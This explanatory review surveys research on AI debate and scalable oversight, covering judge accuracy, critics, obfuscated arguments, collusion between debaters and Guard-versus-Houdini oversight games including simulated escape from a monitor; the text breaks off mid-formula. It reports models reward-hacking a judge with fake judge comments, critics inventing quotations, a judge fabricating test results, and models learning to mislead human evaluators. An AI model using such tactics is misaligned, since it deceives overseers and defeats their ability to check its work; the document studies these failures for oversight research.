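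The trained debater learned some things that were useful to the judge, such as quoting almost twice as many words from the story as the starting version did. Rebuttals seemed to matter little, because the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants' speeches side by side, one for each answer, written without knowledge of the opposing case. Accuracy was 75%, 2 percentage points lower than in debate. On this task, then, the judge gained mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers.

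### Training a single adviser

Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants by the same method. The judge accepted the starting version's answer 36% of the time and the trained version's about 50% of the time. Judge accuracy showed no trend, so acceptance must have risen by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy declined, and the judges' different starting points may explain why the results differ. Khan and colleagues' judge already accepted most of the consultants' answers, whereas Arnesen and colleagues' judge initially rejected most of them and had room to accept more correct ones.

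The trained consultants also argued differently from the trained debaters. They quoted about 70% less than at the start of training, although the amount varied so much that the trend was barely significant. In their second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from their first. Unlike debaters, consultants have no opponent to point out a lack of evidence.

In a related experiment with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on a question-answering task and a programming task with a reward that matched correctness imperfectly. They conclude that this reward led the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. They also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human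 approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the perfect reward did not encourage good explanations, and the model's unconvincing ones led evaluators to mark answers as "unsure".

This setup resembles consultancy because one model makes its case to a person with no opponent. But the model chooses its own answer, as in open consultancy, and training can change how often that answer is right. A rise in approval could mean that the model is more often correct, that it is more persuasive, or both. Ordinary consultancy rules out the first explanation because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. Wen and colleagues can still separate the two explanations because they know which answers were correct, and their setup is closer to how companies train assistants.

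### Training on mathematics problems

In the 2026 training experiments, the debaters choose their own answers and the judge sees the whole problem. These experiments mainly measure how often the proposer's answer is correct, since developers would mostly use the trained model without a debate.

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as a fixed judge. Proposers trained with a critic became more accurate than those trained on the judge's opinion alone, but less accurate than those trained on the correct answers. In the four-turn version, however, the judge got much worse after the first 50 training steps because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. Sometimes it agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final speech, when the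 proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer kept improving even though the judge was rejecting more of its correct solutions. This is probably because the training rewarded a solution for scoring above the average of eight attempts at the same problem, and a critic that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change how the attempts compare with that average. Wells and colleagues caution that the results come from a single run of each protocol and that they worked harder on the debate prompts than on those for the version without a critic.

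*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model gives the verdicts that people give in RLHF. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The proposer's reward was r, the share of verdicts that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

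Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth about as well late in training as at the start, and the proposer's accuracy held steady after its peak.

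| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The stability matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. Part of the stability may come from slower learning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so it had less chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and didn't decline afterwards.

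Training with a critic kept the judge's accuracy from falling as the models improved, but didn't raise it. This result depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment approximated training by selecting among 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that a judge liked best raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging criticisms as well made no detectable difference, but the experiment used only 28 questions and couldn't have detected a small benefit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues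 found in preliminary runs that training with a fixed critic was no better than training without one. The two results are compatible if a proposer needs long training to learn how to persuade the judge despite a fixed critic.

### Why accuracy might keep rising

The argument that judges will become more accurate as debaters get stronger assumes that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose, that the opponent can find the flaw, and that the judge will recognise the flaw when the opponent points it out. If these assumptions hold at every level of strength, added skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest one.

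Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested what happened when they instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, and the result is the best support in the training experiments for the claim that lies are hard to defend. At first the proposer obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned its instructions in front of the judge. After training, it ignored them and solved the problems, presumably because correct solutions won more easily. But the same thing happened without a critic. Training with the judge alone was enough to stop the lying at that stage, so the test doesn't show that an opponent was needed to expose the lies.

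In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of language models read a debate and discuss it before deciding. In panels of similar models, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than minority judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The effect reversed in panels of different models. This suggests that the truth doesn't always have the advantage, but these were discussions among judges, and none of the models had been trained to win.

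If training made false answers as easy to defend as true ones, a debater's ratings for correct and incorrect answers would converge, and judge accuracy in self-play would drift towards 50%. If accuracy dropped early and then levelled off, there would be a less worrying explanation. Many models are reluctant to defend false answers, and training removes that reluctance along with any help it gave the judge. In the mathematics experiment, critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later.

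### Flaws that the opponent can't find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the most serious objection to the second premise, which she called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may be able to build an argument containing an error that no one, including the debater, can find.

The standard example uses prime numbers. Suppose debater A claims that x, the product of two very large primes, is itself prime. A divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, because the smaller prime factor lies in one of the ranges. Debater B can know that A is wrong, since there are quick tests for whether a number is prime. But to say which subclaim is false, B would have to factor x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for very large numbers. If B must then choose one subclaim to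 debate, it picks the false one 1% of the time and loses the other 99% because it is attacking a true statement.

A judge could run the quick test too, so this lie would fail in practice. But a lie could succeed when the opponent has good reason to disbelieve a conclusion and can't turn that reason into something the judge can check. Stronger debaters are better at finding errors and at making arguments in which errors are hard to find. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, and it isn't obvious which ability will improve faster.

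If obfuscation became a problem, judge accuracy would probably rise with debater strength at first, then fall once debaters could build obfuscated arguments. It would fall mostly on questions that need long arguments, and extra rounds of debate wouldn't restore it. The clearest sign would be opponents that identified the wrong answers when experimenters asked them directly but lost the debates about them.

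One defence is to let a debate end undecided. The research plan behind Radhakrishnan's experiments allowed this when neither side had made a complete case, so that the judge wouldn't have to rule on an argument nobody could follow. This avoids some wrong verdicts, but it leaves questions unanswered, and a losing debater could obfuscate to avoid defeat.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes the opponent's task instead. Debater A, the prover, still breaks its argument into subclaims. Debater B, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to name the false one. In the example, B can say 99% for every range. Together these estimates imply that about one of the 100 subclaims is false, which is enough to defeat an argument that needs all of them to be true. A could win by showing that one of the estimates is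 wrong, but A doesn't know where the factor is either. The proof depends on this symmetry. If no feasible computation can tell the false subclaim from the true ones, A can't gain from B's failure to do so.

B's estimates don't need to be perfect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when there are q subclaims, further obfuscation in the next round adds an error of at most 1/q² to B's probability. If each of the q estimates is off by that much, the errors add up to 1/q, or 1% for 100 subclaims.

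The guarantee therefore needs stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. This condition also restricts honest debaters. If x really were prime, an honest prover who argued range by range could lose to an estimator who gave each range a 1% chance of being wrong, and would have to find a more stable argument. For some true answers there may be no such argument. The two debaters also need comparable computing power, and training has to bring both close to good play.

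That last condition may be hard to meet. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in this game on long texts with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Debaters who cooperate

Debate also fails if the opponent finds the flaw and keeps quiet. The two debaters are usually copies of one model, so if that model had some reason to get a false answer accepted, both copies would have it. The rewards are meant to prevent this. When one debater gets r and the other gets 1 − r, their total is always 1, so they can't increase it by cooperating. But this works only to the extent that the rewards have shaped the model's behavior.

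Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a test that comes close to deliberate collusion. They told the proposer to give wrong answers and told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant supporting the proposer whenever it was wrong. At first the critic often missed or accepted blatant errors. With training, the rewards overrode the instructions to cooperate, and the proposer went back to solving the problems. Its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debaters without these instructions, although the judge's verdicts were worse. However, a prompt is a weak way to induce collusion, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call this a mild test compared with one where a model had acquired the tendency in earlier training.

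Debaters who share no aim can also fail to challenge each other. When Wells and colleagues had two debaters each propose a solution, the debaters often proposed essentially the same one, then agreed or argued about superficial details. If that solution is wrong, the judge hears no useful objection, which is one reason Wells and colleagues preferred a format with a critic.

Experimenters could detect cooperation by comparing how judge accuracy changes with debater strength in debates between copies of the same debater and in debates against a separately trained opponent. If copies were cooperating, accuracy would fall only in the debates between copies. The fall could be sudden, because cooperation might benefit the copies only once each could rely on the other to cooperate. The debater with the correct answer would also leave out objections against its own copy that it raises against other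 opponents.

### Arguments that exploit the judge

The third premise has been the weakest in the training experiments so far. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested it by training critics with an answer key on solutions from a fixed proposer. A critic rewarded for classifying the solutions correctly learned to do so with reasonable accuracy, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could identify wrong solutions but had trouble persuading the judge, which may have responded to critiques too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from.

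Critics sometimes found it easier to persuade the judge with false criticism. After the experimenters weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, critics learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem. These tactics easily swayed the judge. Letting the proposer reply made the verdicts more reliable, even though the proposer spent part of its reply writing in capital letters and making accusations.

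A questioner in *Empirical Progress on Debate* raised the worry that training debaters to win would teach them to manipulate. The speaker answered that the other debater has to point out the manipulation, and that judges could refuse to believe anyone who breaks agreed rules of good faith. The critics in these experiments show that pointing out manipulation works only if the proposer still has a turn to object and the judge can verify the objection.

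Another proposed defence is to use several judges, on the theory that an argument that fools one may not fool the rest. Carro and colleagues tried this with debates about little-known scientific and technical developments. When groups of people cast weighted votes, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. For language models, no way of combining judges brought a significant improvement. The debaters weren't trained against these judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group would be harder to exploit.

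If a model learned to exploit the judge, its win rate would rise while the judge's accuracy fell, as in the mathematics runs without a critic. If the critic were exploiting the judge, the judge would reject more and more correct answers. A second judge that played no part in training can reveal exploitation earlier, because tricks fitted to one judge should work less well on another. Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge their debaters and consultants at each stage of training. For debaters, its verdicts gave nearly the same win rates as those of the judge used in training, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that much of what they had learned worked only on the training judge.

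## What a stronger judge adds

A strong judge may be good at answering the question alone, or at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. These abilities don't always go together. A student who has memorised an answer may still be talked out of it by a clever argument for a different one. A careful reader who knows nothing about the subject may notice that one debater keeps dodging an objection. Experimenters can measure the first ability by asking the judge the question before the debate, but they have to infer the second from how the judge's accuracy changes afterwards.

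A simple model shows how both abilities affect the benefit of debate. Let a be the judge's accuracy alone, and d its accuracy when it decides purely on the arguments. If the judge keeps its own answer on a share s of the questions and follows the arguments on the rest, then

accuracy after the debate = s × a + (1 − s) × d

Debate changes the judge's accuracy by (1 − s) × (d − a) compared with answering alone. This assumes that the questions on which the judge trusts itself are no easier than the others, which is too pessimistic for a judge that can tell which questions it is likely to get right. In the model, debate helps only if d is higher than a. A more capable judge usually has a higher d and a higher a, so it can be more accurate after debates than a weaker judge and still gain less from them.

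Some judges also have more to gain from the hidden text than others. Performance gap recovered allows for this by dividing a judge's gain from the debate by their gain from reading the text. Suppose one judge scores 50% alone, 62% after a debate and 70% with the text, while a better reader scores 50%, 74% and 90%. The first judge gained 12 points from the debate and would gain 20 from the text, while the better reader gained 24 and would gain 40. Both recovered 60% of their gap, so debate replaced the text equally well for each.

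The measure is sensitive to small errors when the gap is small. If reading the text would add only four points, a two-point error in the judge's accuracy after the debate changes the result by half the gap. Closed tasks have no hidden text, so experimenters have to compare the judge's accuracy with another baseline, such as its accuracy when working alone or the accuracy of the stronger model.

### A floor and a ceiling

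Khan and colleagues had several language models judge the same transcripts. More capable models judged debates more accurately but were barely better at judging consultancies. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts also raised accuracy in debate but not in consultancy.

Voting cancels mistakes that differ between verdicts, but it can't correct a mistake that most verdicts share. If a consultant leaves out a passage from a story the judges can't read, every judge of the transcript lacks that passage, and neither a cleverer judge nor a larger panel can supply it. In a debate, the opponent has usually quoted something relevant, and a stronger judge can use it better.

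Kenton and colleagues compared four judges, from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. The weakest judge gained nothing from debate. The strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse on closed tasks after a debate than when it answered the question directly.

These results suggest that debate helps only judges of intermediate ability. If a judge is too weak, it can't tell which argument is better, so d is close to 50% however good the debaters are. If a judge is strong enough that its own answers are already as good as the arguments could make them, a is at least as high as d, so debate can't improve its accuracy and may reduce it. For example, if each judge keeps its own answer half the time, a judge with a = 50% and d = 50% gains nothing, one with a = 60% and d = 80% gains ten points, and one with a = 92% and d = 86% loses three.

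Four judges are too few to establish such a pattern, and the models differed in more than ability. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that language models may be unused to judging debates, because they are mostly trained to answer questions directly. If so, a drop in accuracy would reflect a lack of practice rather than a true ceiling. All of these models are several generations old, so the studies from 2026 are a better test.

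### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues, whose judges saw the whole problem, tested whether a critic helped a weaker judge decide if a proposer's solution was correct. They measured the judges by macro-F1 because most of the proposed solutions were correct. On such data a judge can be fairly accurate by accepting everything, and consultancy pushes judges in that direction. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. Each is calculated as

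F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all 100 is right 75% of the time. Its F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. Another judge accepts 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones. It is also right 75% of the time, but its verdicts, unlike the first judge's, could help a developer decide which solutions to reward. Its F1 scores are 0.83 and 0.55, so its macro-F1 is 0.69.

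The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the judge's macro-F1 changed when debate replaced consultancy. One point is 0.01 in macro-F1.

| Proposer and critic (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 |
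| Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't predict the benefit. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of its problems and gained almost nothing. The gap between debater and judge doesn't explain the results either. The first and fourth pairs have nearly the same gap, about nine percentage points, but opposite outcomes.

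The benefit instead tracked how much better the critic was than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points better (the smaller Qwen pair). All the debaters, including those in these two pairs, were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so a debater's skill at checking didn't help the judge unless it exceeded the judge's own.

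In the three successful pairs, the judge improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. These wrong approvals fell by seven to ten percentage points as a share of all verdicts. Opus 4.5 also rejected fewer correct solutions. When it saw only a solution, it tended to reject correct answers to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. Reading the critic's opening made it accept correct answers 33 percentage points more often.

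### Whether the judge checks the criticism

Elasky and colleagues' second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims. To examine this, they had Claude Opus read samples of verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairs, the judge had done so in 78–100% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic. Qwen3-4B checked in 61–67% of cases without a critic and in 25–53% with one, a decline similar to gpt-oss-20B's.

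One of the programming problems is to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, worked through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted an incorrect program. The critic pointed out that a tree with n nodes must have a total of at least 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. The judge then made up a test with three nodes, saw that the program would produce a tree with a total of five when the required total was smaller, and changed its verdict.

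On another problem, the critic correctly warned the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that the proposed program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table of test results in which the program had a special rule for zero, though the code contains no such rule. The judge then accepted the wrong program with 99% confidence.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough by itself. A judge that checks carefully might still gain nothing from a critic who knows no more than it does. A judge that only summarises might gain a lot by trusting an excellent critic, but it would have no defence against a dishonest one. The records of checking also come from a single model's reading of the transcripts, and no people labelled the same transcripts for comparison.

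### The same transcripts with a better judge

To change only the judge, Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B rejudge the programming transcripts from the larger Qwen pair. This judge is the same model as the proposer and critic. The table gives macro-F1 for both judges on 976 problems.

| What the judge sees | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
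| The solution and the proposer's defence (consultancy) | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The solution and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The stronger judge was far more accurate than the weaker one in consultancy but no more accurate in debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Khan and colleagues had found the reverse on questions about stories the judges could not read. There, better judges were more accurate in debate but hardly more accurate in consultancy.

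The difference probably comes from what the judge can check. Greater capability is of little help to a judge who can't see the story and has to rely on what the consultant chooses to quote. When the judge can see the program and test it, a more capable one will find more of the errors unaided. In debate, the smaller Qwen judge was already close to the critic's accuracy, and the larger judge knew no more than the critic, so it had little room to do better. The experimenters would presumably have needed a better critic to raise accuracy in debate further.

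This supports the idea of a ceiling, but a milder one than in Kenton and colleagues' results. When the judge became as capable as the critic, most of the benefit disappeared, but debate did no harm. The smaller judge with a critic did better than the larger judge without one (0.846 against 0.801). For a developer deciding how to use computing power on this task, adding a critic was therefore more useful than using a larger judge.

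The size of the benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example of its own and name a failing input before rejecting a solution. Qwen3.5-35B sometimes responded by inventing bugs. In one case, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for overwriting the end of a list, even though the line above the supposed error prevents that.

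When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the smaller judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score in debate barely changed. Debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate. With both the shorter prompt and the larger judge, it fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. But the shorter prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that judge began to give verdicts in a format the experimenters' program couldn't read. Differences between judges therefore partly reflect how well the prompt suits each one.

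### People and models in front of one debater

In their 2026 comparison of people and language models, Carro and colleagues kept the debater fixed and changed only the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about scientific and technological developments. Each question paired a true statement with a false one. For example, one true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false statement paired with it was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then given up because such flights weren't viable.

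The judges could see the whole question, and neither side had a hidden text to quote from. Each judge first chose a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then read a three-round debate with up to 100 words per turn and chose again. The human judges had no special knowledge of the subjects, read only one debate each, and were instructed not to look anything up.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate | Change in points |
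|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

After correction for multiple tests, only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B are statistically significant. In the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, "weaker" means weaker than the debater. All the models knew much more than the people did on these questions.

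The human result needs some caution because the 92 people began below 50%, so those who had merely guessed would have improved on average by guessing again. Their final 57.6% is also not clearly above chance for a group of that size. Two other conditions, in which people read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, provide better evidence. Before the discussion, accuracy had risen from 52% to 63% among the 127 people in one condition and from 50% to 54% among the 105 in the other. Across all three conditions, the 324 people improved from 48% to 59%, a gain of about ten points, compared with sixteen for the first 92 alone.

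Consultancy didn't improve people's accuracy. Among 80 judges who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. About a fifth of them changed a wrong answer to a right one, and slightly more did the opposite. With debate, 21% corrected a wrong answer and only 4% abandoned a right one. Yet judges' confidence rose more after consultancy, by 16 points compared with 10 after debate.

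### What the floor measures

People's accuracy rose, while that of all three small models fell. This suggests that the floor is not just a minimum level of accuracy, because people should then have been below it and the small models above it. The small models knew a fair number of the answers but were bad at weighing arguments.

Much of the lost accuracy came from the order in which the arguments appeared. Carro and colleagues showed every debate to the judge models twice, once with each side first. Gemma 3 4B was right 68% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27% of the time when it came second, so it chose the first argument in about 70% of debates. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83% and 42%. Averaging over both orders makes the comparison between debaters fair, but the judge still fails to use what it knows. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned belief, the order made no significant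 difference.

The evidence for a ceiling is weaker in this study. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater in ability to benefit, while the small models are too weak to evaluate its arguments. The result for GPT-5.2 makes this hard to accept, because GPT-5.2 is newer and generally more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should be closer to the debater and gain less. The two were equally accurate before the debates, at about 85%, but GPT-5.2 was 11 points ahead afterwards. Neither accuracy alone nor distance from the debater explains that difference. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the gap in ability directly.

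They also suggest an explanation. Debate may help most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an answer it already holds. A person may never have thought about American policy on supersonic flight, but may remember Concorde as soon as a debater mentions it. The model judges had probably seen most of these facts in training, so the debates added little except reasons to doubt them. This would also explain why model judges gained so much in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where they couldn't have known the answer in advance.

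In the study's small test with human judges, those who were less confident before the debate improved by about four points more than confident ones, wherever the experimenters drew the line between the groups. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and none of the studies has compared human judges of different measured ability using the same debaters.

### Leaving less for the judge to do

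Collaboration between consultants could also spare a weak judge the hardest part of the task. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two consultants start with different answers and try to find the source of their disagreement. After each turn, a consultant could keep its answer or adopt the other's. In the comparison debates, neither debater could change its answer.

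The experimenters used only expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant initially chose the right answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table gives simple averages over three datasets and two pairs of consultants.

| Judge | Alone | Two separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 59% | 52% | 62% |
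| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 55% | 47% | 62% |

Most of debate's apparent improvement on the judge alone comes from narrowing the choice to two answers, one of which is always right. A judge who tossed a coin between them would score 50%. Gemma 3 4B scored between 41% and 52% in all six combinations of dataset and consultants, so there is little sign that it learned anything from the arguments. The same model had scored 47.5%, slightly below chance, in the debates of a separate study by Carro and colleagues.

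GPT-4o-mini was slightly less accurate than Gemma 3 4B when answering alone, but five percentage points more accurate after debates. Its accuracy was 64–69% in three of the six combinations and well below 50% in the other three. Again, a judge's accuracy when answering alone was a poor predictor of how well it would use arguments.

Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges on each dataset by their accuracy alone. With the lowest-ranked judges, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average. With the two higher ranks, debate was better by 3.7 and 2.8 points. They conclude that weaker judges find it easier to verify a consensus than to decide between opposing arguments.

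This fits the idea of a floor, but the evidence is limited. It covers one pair of consultants and three datasets, and the same rank can refer to different models on different datasets. GPT-4o-mini ranked below Gemma 3 4B on one dataset and above it on another. The comparison is also between two protocols, so it doesn't show how capable a judge must be before it does better with debate than by answering alone.

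Disagreement resolution makes the judge's ability matter less because it leaves the judge almost nothing to decide. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy was essentially that of the consultants. Always accepting the better consultant's first answer would have scored about 65%, slightly more than the 62% after discussion, although a judge wouldn't normally know which consultant was better.

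Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are generally honest and follow their instructions. If both consultants prefer the same false answer, the judge in disagreement resolution will almost certainly accept it. A weak judge has a harder task in debate, but may hear the objection to the false answer. Disagreement resolution is therefore most attractive when people trust the consultants' intentions and mainly worry about mistakes.

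### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Researchers often use a weak language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. They hope that a small model judging a large one resembles a person judging a much more capable system. Carro and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because people and models responded differently to debates by the same debater. Someone who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge would have concluded that debate lowers accuracy and is no better than consultancy, but debate raised people's accuracy and consultancy didn't.

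A model could be a poor stand-in for a human judge because its accuracy before the debate is different. If it already answers 85% of the questions correctly, a debate can correct few of its answers and could turn many right ones wrong. Carro and colleagues tried to remove this difference by instructing models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Among people who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after a debate. Among models assigned a false belief, accuracy rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 18% to 27% for GPT-4o, but fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2.

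These figures don't show that models are more stubborn than people. The prompt instructed the model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model that kept its answer may only have given more weight to the first instruction. Telling a model to hold a mistaken belief may not be a good way to simulate a person who really holds it.

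Confidence also differed between human judges and the models standing in for them. Among people pooled from the debate and group-discussion conditions, those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole pool. Among the models with assigned beliefs, confidence mostly reflected whether an answer agreed with the assigned belief. A protocol that acts only on confident verdicts could therefore work with human judges but fail with these models.

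Matching a model to people on accuracy alone won't solve this, because a model with as much knowledge as a person can still pick whichever argument comes first. A better test would give people and the model the same debates and compare which answers each of them changes. Training the judge on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, partly solves the problem, but only for the kinds of argument those people had seen.

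The mismatch matters less when the final judge will be a model anyway. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the small model is the actual supervisor, so the way it judges directly affects what the stronger model learns. The losses among Carro and colleagues' small models and the unchecked criticism in Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairs are then direct evidence about the system developers would use. Before training, developers can measure both of Elasky and colleagues' conditions on problems with known answers.

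## Overseer and adversary ratings in four oversight games

The experiments described so far usually strengthened either the debaters or the judge and kept the other fixed. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues varied both. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an adversary that tries to defeat oversight, called Houdini. They had language models play both roles in four games: debate, a social deduction game, a search for faults hidden in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its monitor.

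### From win rates to two curves

Every model plays Guard against every model playing Houdini. A square table records the share of games each Guard won against each Houdini. Engels and colleagues then fit two ratings for each model, one as Guard and one as Houdini, so that the 400-point Elo formula predicts these shares as well as possible. These two ratings are the model's domain Elos for that game.

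A model with a domain Elo of 150 as Guard and 50 as Houdini should win 64% of the time when it oversees a copy of itself. A gap between the two ratings therefore shows which role the game favours when both players are equally able.

Engels and colleagues then plot each domain Elo against the model's general Elo, a measure of overall ability. The general Elo scores come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The 14 models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B at 1103 to ChatGPT-4o at 1377. This gives each game a Guard curve and a Houdini curve. If a curve has a slope of 1.5, a model with 100 more points of general Elo has 150 more points of domain Elo in that role.

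When Guards and Houdinis gain general Elo at the same rate, the side with the steeper slope improves its win rate. With hypothetical slopes of 0.5 for Guards and 1.5 for Houdinis, another 200 points of general Elo on both sides would erase a Guard's 200-point lead and lower its win rate from 76% to 50%. A human Guard doesn't improve from year to year, so only the Houdini slope matters in that case.

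### The double ReLU

Engels and colleagues expect domain Elo to depend on general Elo g in three stages:

- domain Elo = E1, when g is at or below a threshold g1
- domain Elo = E1 + α × (g − g1), when g is between g1 and a higher threshold g2
- domain Elo = E2, when g is at or above g2

Here α is the slope, (E2 − E1) / (g2 − g1). The lower plateau covers players who can't play the game. For example, a toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly brighter toddler. Between the thresholds, skill rises with ability, and a straight line is the simplest assumption about how much. The upper plateau covers players who already play as well as the game allows, such as two perfect tic-tac-toe players, who always draw even if one is much cleverer.

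The curve gets its name from the ReLU, a function common in neural networks that is zero for negative inputs and equals its input otherwise. Subtracting a ReLU that starts rising at g2 from one that starts rising at g1 gives a ramp that is flat at both ends.

A group of models may not cover all three stages. Fourteen chess club members, for instance, would probably all be on the slope. So for each curve Engels and colleagues compare four fits: a straight line with two free parameters, a line with a lower plateau or with an upper plateau (three parameters each), and the full double ReLU with four. They choose the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion,

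AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

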